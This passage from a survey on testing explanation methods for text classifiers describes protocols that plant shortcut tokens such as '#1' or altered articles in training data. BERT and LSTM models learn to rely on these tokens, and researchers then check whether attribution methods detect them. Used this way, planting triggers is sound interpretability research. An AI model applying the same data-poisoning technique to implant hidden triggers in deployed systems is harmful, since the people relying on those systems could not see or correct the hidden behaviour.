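2. Sample texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set each label to match it. Add these texts to the original training data, and build a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
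3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. Check that the first model relies on the shortcut.
5. Run each explanation method on that model.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the inserted tokens.

The researchers tried three types of shortcut. In the simplest, "#0" or "#1" determines the label by itself. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For the two more complex types, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every strange token as a signal.

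The check in step 4 passes if the model trained on mixed data gets almost everything right on the test set where every text has the shortcut, and the model trained on the original data does no better than chance. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, BERT trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% and an LSTM at least 99.8%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. A model that had learned only one of the two single-token markers would score about 75%, because it would have to guess on half the texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

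Bastings and colleagues scored the explanations by precision among the top k tokens, where k is the number of inserted tokens, so this precision equals token F1. They also used mean rank, the average position of the lowest-ranked inserted token. If two inserted tokens rank first and sixth, precision is 0.5, the lowest-ranked token is at position 6, and average precision is 0.67.

The study covered 16 configurations of three gradient-based methods. The configurations differ in how they combine the numbers for each token, which baseline they compare the text with, and whether they explain the probability or the raw score behind it. Such small details could have a large effect. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. For one film review, the word "eastwood" had the highest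 score under one gradient method, the lowest under another and under LIME, and a middling score under Integrated Gradients, so a developer who suspected the model of relying on names could find support for either answer.

### Making sure the model has to use it

Inserting a feature that perfectly predicts the label doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, because the model can still rely on the original evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem in an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds. The test's designers had matched the background to the animal and treated the background as the correct explanation. But a model trained on the pictures could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

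They weaken the original evidence by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new label. Without that feature, a classifier's expected accuracy cannot exceed r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.8, a model that is right 95% of the time must be using the planted feature for some of its predictions. With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the planted feature is the only useful evidence.

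Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every article to "the" in the "positive" reviews and to "a" in the "negative" ones. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. Its attention weights hardly reflected this, since articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. This may be partly because the classifier mixes information between neighbouring words.

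In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. All the articles in the other half were the same randomly chosen word, so they were useless as evidence. The classifier was again over 97% accurate, but its attention varied greatly between training runs and was sometimes higher on the useless articles.

The researchers also tested two models that select their own rationales, Lei and colleagues' design and a later variant. When all the articles matched the label, both models selected them almost perfectly, except for the variant at its lowest selection rate, which tended to select the first few words of a review. When half the articles were useless, both still selected almost only articles, but they included useless ones and missed useful ones. Lei and colleagues' design did worse on this test. Selections that are faithful by construction can therefore still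 mislead a reader.

A planted feature can also affect the prediction by its absence. If only positive reviews contain "#1", the model can predict "negative" because the marker is missing, which leaves no token to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the correct answer every place where a feature could have appeared. In photographs, they found that explanation methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

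The beer review experiments give a stronger guarantee than the protocol of Bastings and colleagues, but they train the classifier on random labels, so it does nothing useful. The classifier that Bastings and colleagues train on mixed data still classifies ordinary reviews well. Random labels need no human annotation, however, so the beer review method would work in any language with enough text.

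### References that follow from the task

Some tasks come with a natural reference. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) starts from question-answering datasets in which the passage may or may not contain the answer. It keeps the question fixed and has the model classify whether the passage contains an answer. If the passage does, the sentence with the answer is the reference. The datasets already record where each answer is, so nobody has to annotate anything new.

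The benchmark uses five test sets, with passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, and supplies two trained models. Rychener and colleagues use only passages that contain an answer and that the model classified correctly. Each combination of model and test set has between 5,066 and 9,444 usable passages, far more than most collections of human rationales contain.

The researchers score explanations by sentence. Their first metric is the share of passages in which the top-ranked sentence is the right one. The second is average precision, which here is 1 divided by the rank of the right sentence. A random ranking of a five-sentence passage would average 0.46. The third, which they treat as secondary, compares the right sentence's score with the mean and spread of the other sentences' scores. It squares the difference, so an explanation also rates highly when it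 gives the right sentence an unusually low score.

The reference depends on the assumption that the model needs the answer sentence. Rychener and colleagues cite an analysis of the original dataset in which one sentence was enough to answer 86.4% of the questions. When they tested the assumption on their own models, removing the answer sentence lowered the predicted probability much more than removing everything else did. This supports the reference on average, but a model could still classify some passages by how well their topic matches the question.

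Another option is to measure the reference importance on the model itself. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) do this for silhouettes of artificial birds, time series made from the birds' outlines, and tables of numbers. They remove a part of the bird, such as a wing, and record how much the model's output changes. They build on an earlier framework for bird images, which includes birds with missing parts in the training data so that a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the model. Their framework doesn't cover text, but a similar design might train a classifier on texts with words missing.

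The table shows how closely five of the nine methods matched the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE hides random regions of the input and records the effect. Dashes mark combinations that the study did not test.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
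| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

No method does well on everything, and the results again depend on the metric. LIME has the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest score, 0.932, on a ranking metric related to ROC-AUC, where the two gradient methods score about 0.5. The near-perfect result for gradients on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers define importance there as the change in output when a value falls by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Ju and colleagues found the same problem with deletion, where the method that most resembles the test scores best.

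### Are planted cues too easy?

An inserted "#1" is much simpler than most natural evidence. A real reviewer may express the same opinion in several ways, take part of it back, or rely on tone, and a method that finds "#1" could fail on all of these. Training on planted evidence also changes what the model learns. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept that artificial data may not capture the complexity of real applications, and see their tests as a complement to evaluation on real data.

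Bastings and colleagues reply that some natural shortcuts are just as simple. They cite studies in which BERT learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Other classifiers rely too heavily on negation when predicting contradiction, or on the names of social groups when predicting toxicity. The rating example shows why they tested context and order, because "3" alone doesn't make a review negative. They limit their claims to shortcuts made of words, which they think are probably the most important faults that highlighted words can reveal.

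A method's failure to find planted evidence is more informative than its success. If attention scores barely highlight the articles that decide the label in the beer reviews, there is little reason to trust them to identify subtler evidence. Success may not carry over even to another planted feature. In the photograph experiments of Zhou and colleagues, SHAP was the best method overall, but its performance depended strongly on the kind of change they made to the image. It detected watermarks better when they were more visible, although people need the most help with faint ones.

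Researchers can also make the cues more realistic. The articles in the beer reviews are ordinary words, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce more natural features. They advise doing a dry run before analysing a real model. A developer who suspects that a hate speech classifier relies on group names could train a version that has to rely on them, then check whether the planned explanation method shows this. A dry run requires being able to train a similar model, which rules it out for many commercial systems.

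The four approaches in the table answer different questions, so a good result on one can't replace a test on another.

| Approach | Question it answers | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | Does the explanation select the words people would mark? | Annotated texts | Whether the model used those words |
| Planted evidence | Does the method find a cue that the model has to use? | A model trained or chosen for the test, and proof that it uses the cue | Whether the method also finds natural evidence |
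| Removing words | Does the prediction change without the selected words? | Access to the model's output | Whether it changed only because the altered text was strange |
| Expert judgement | Would a specialist accept the selected text as grounds for the decision? | A specialist's time for every new set of explanations | Whether the model decided on those grounds |
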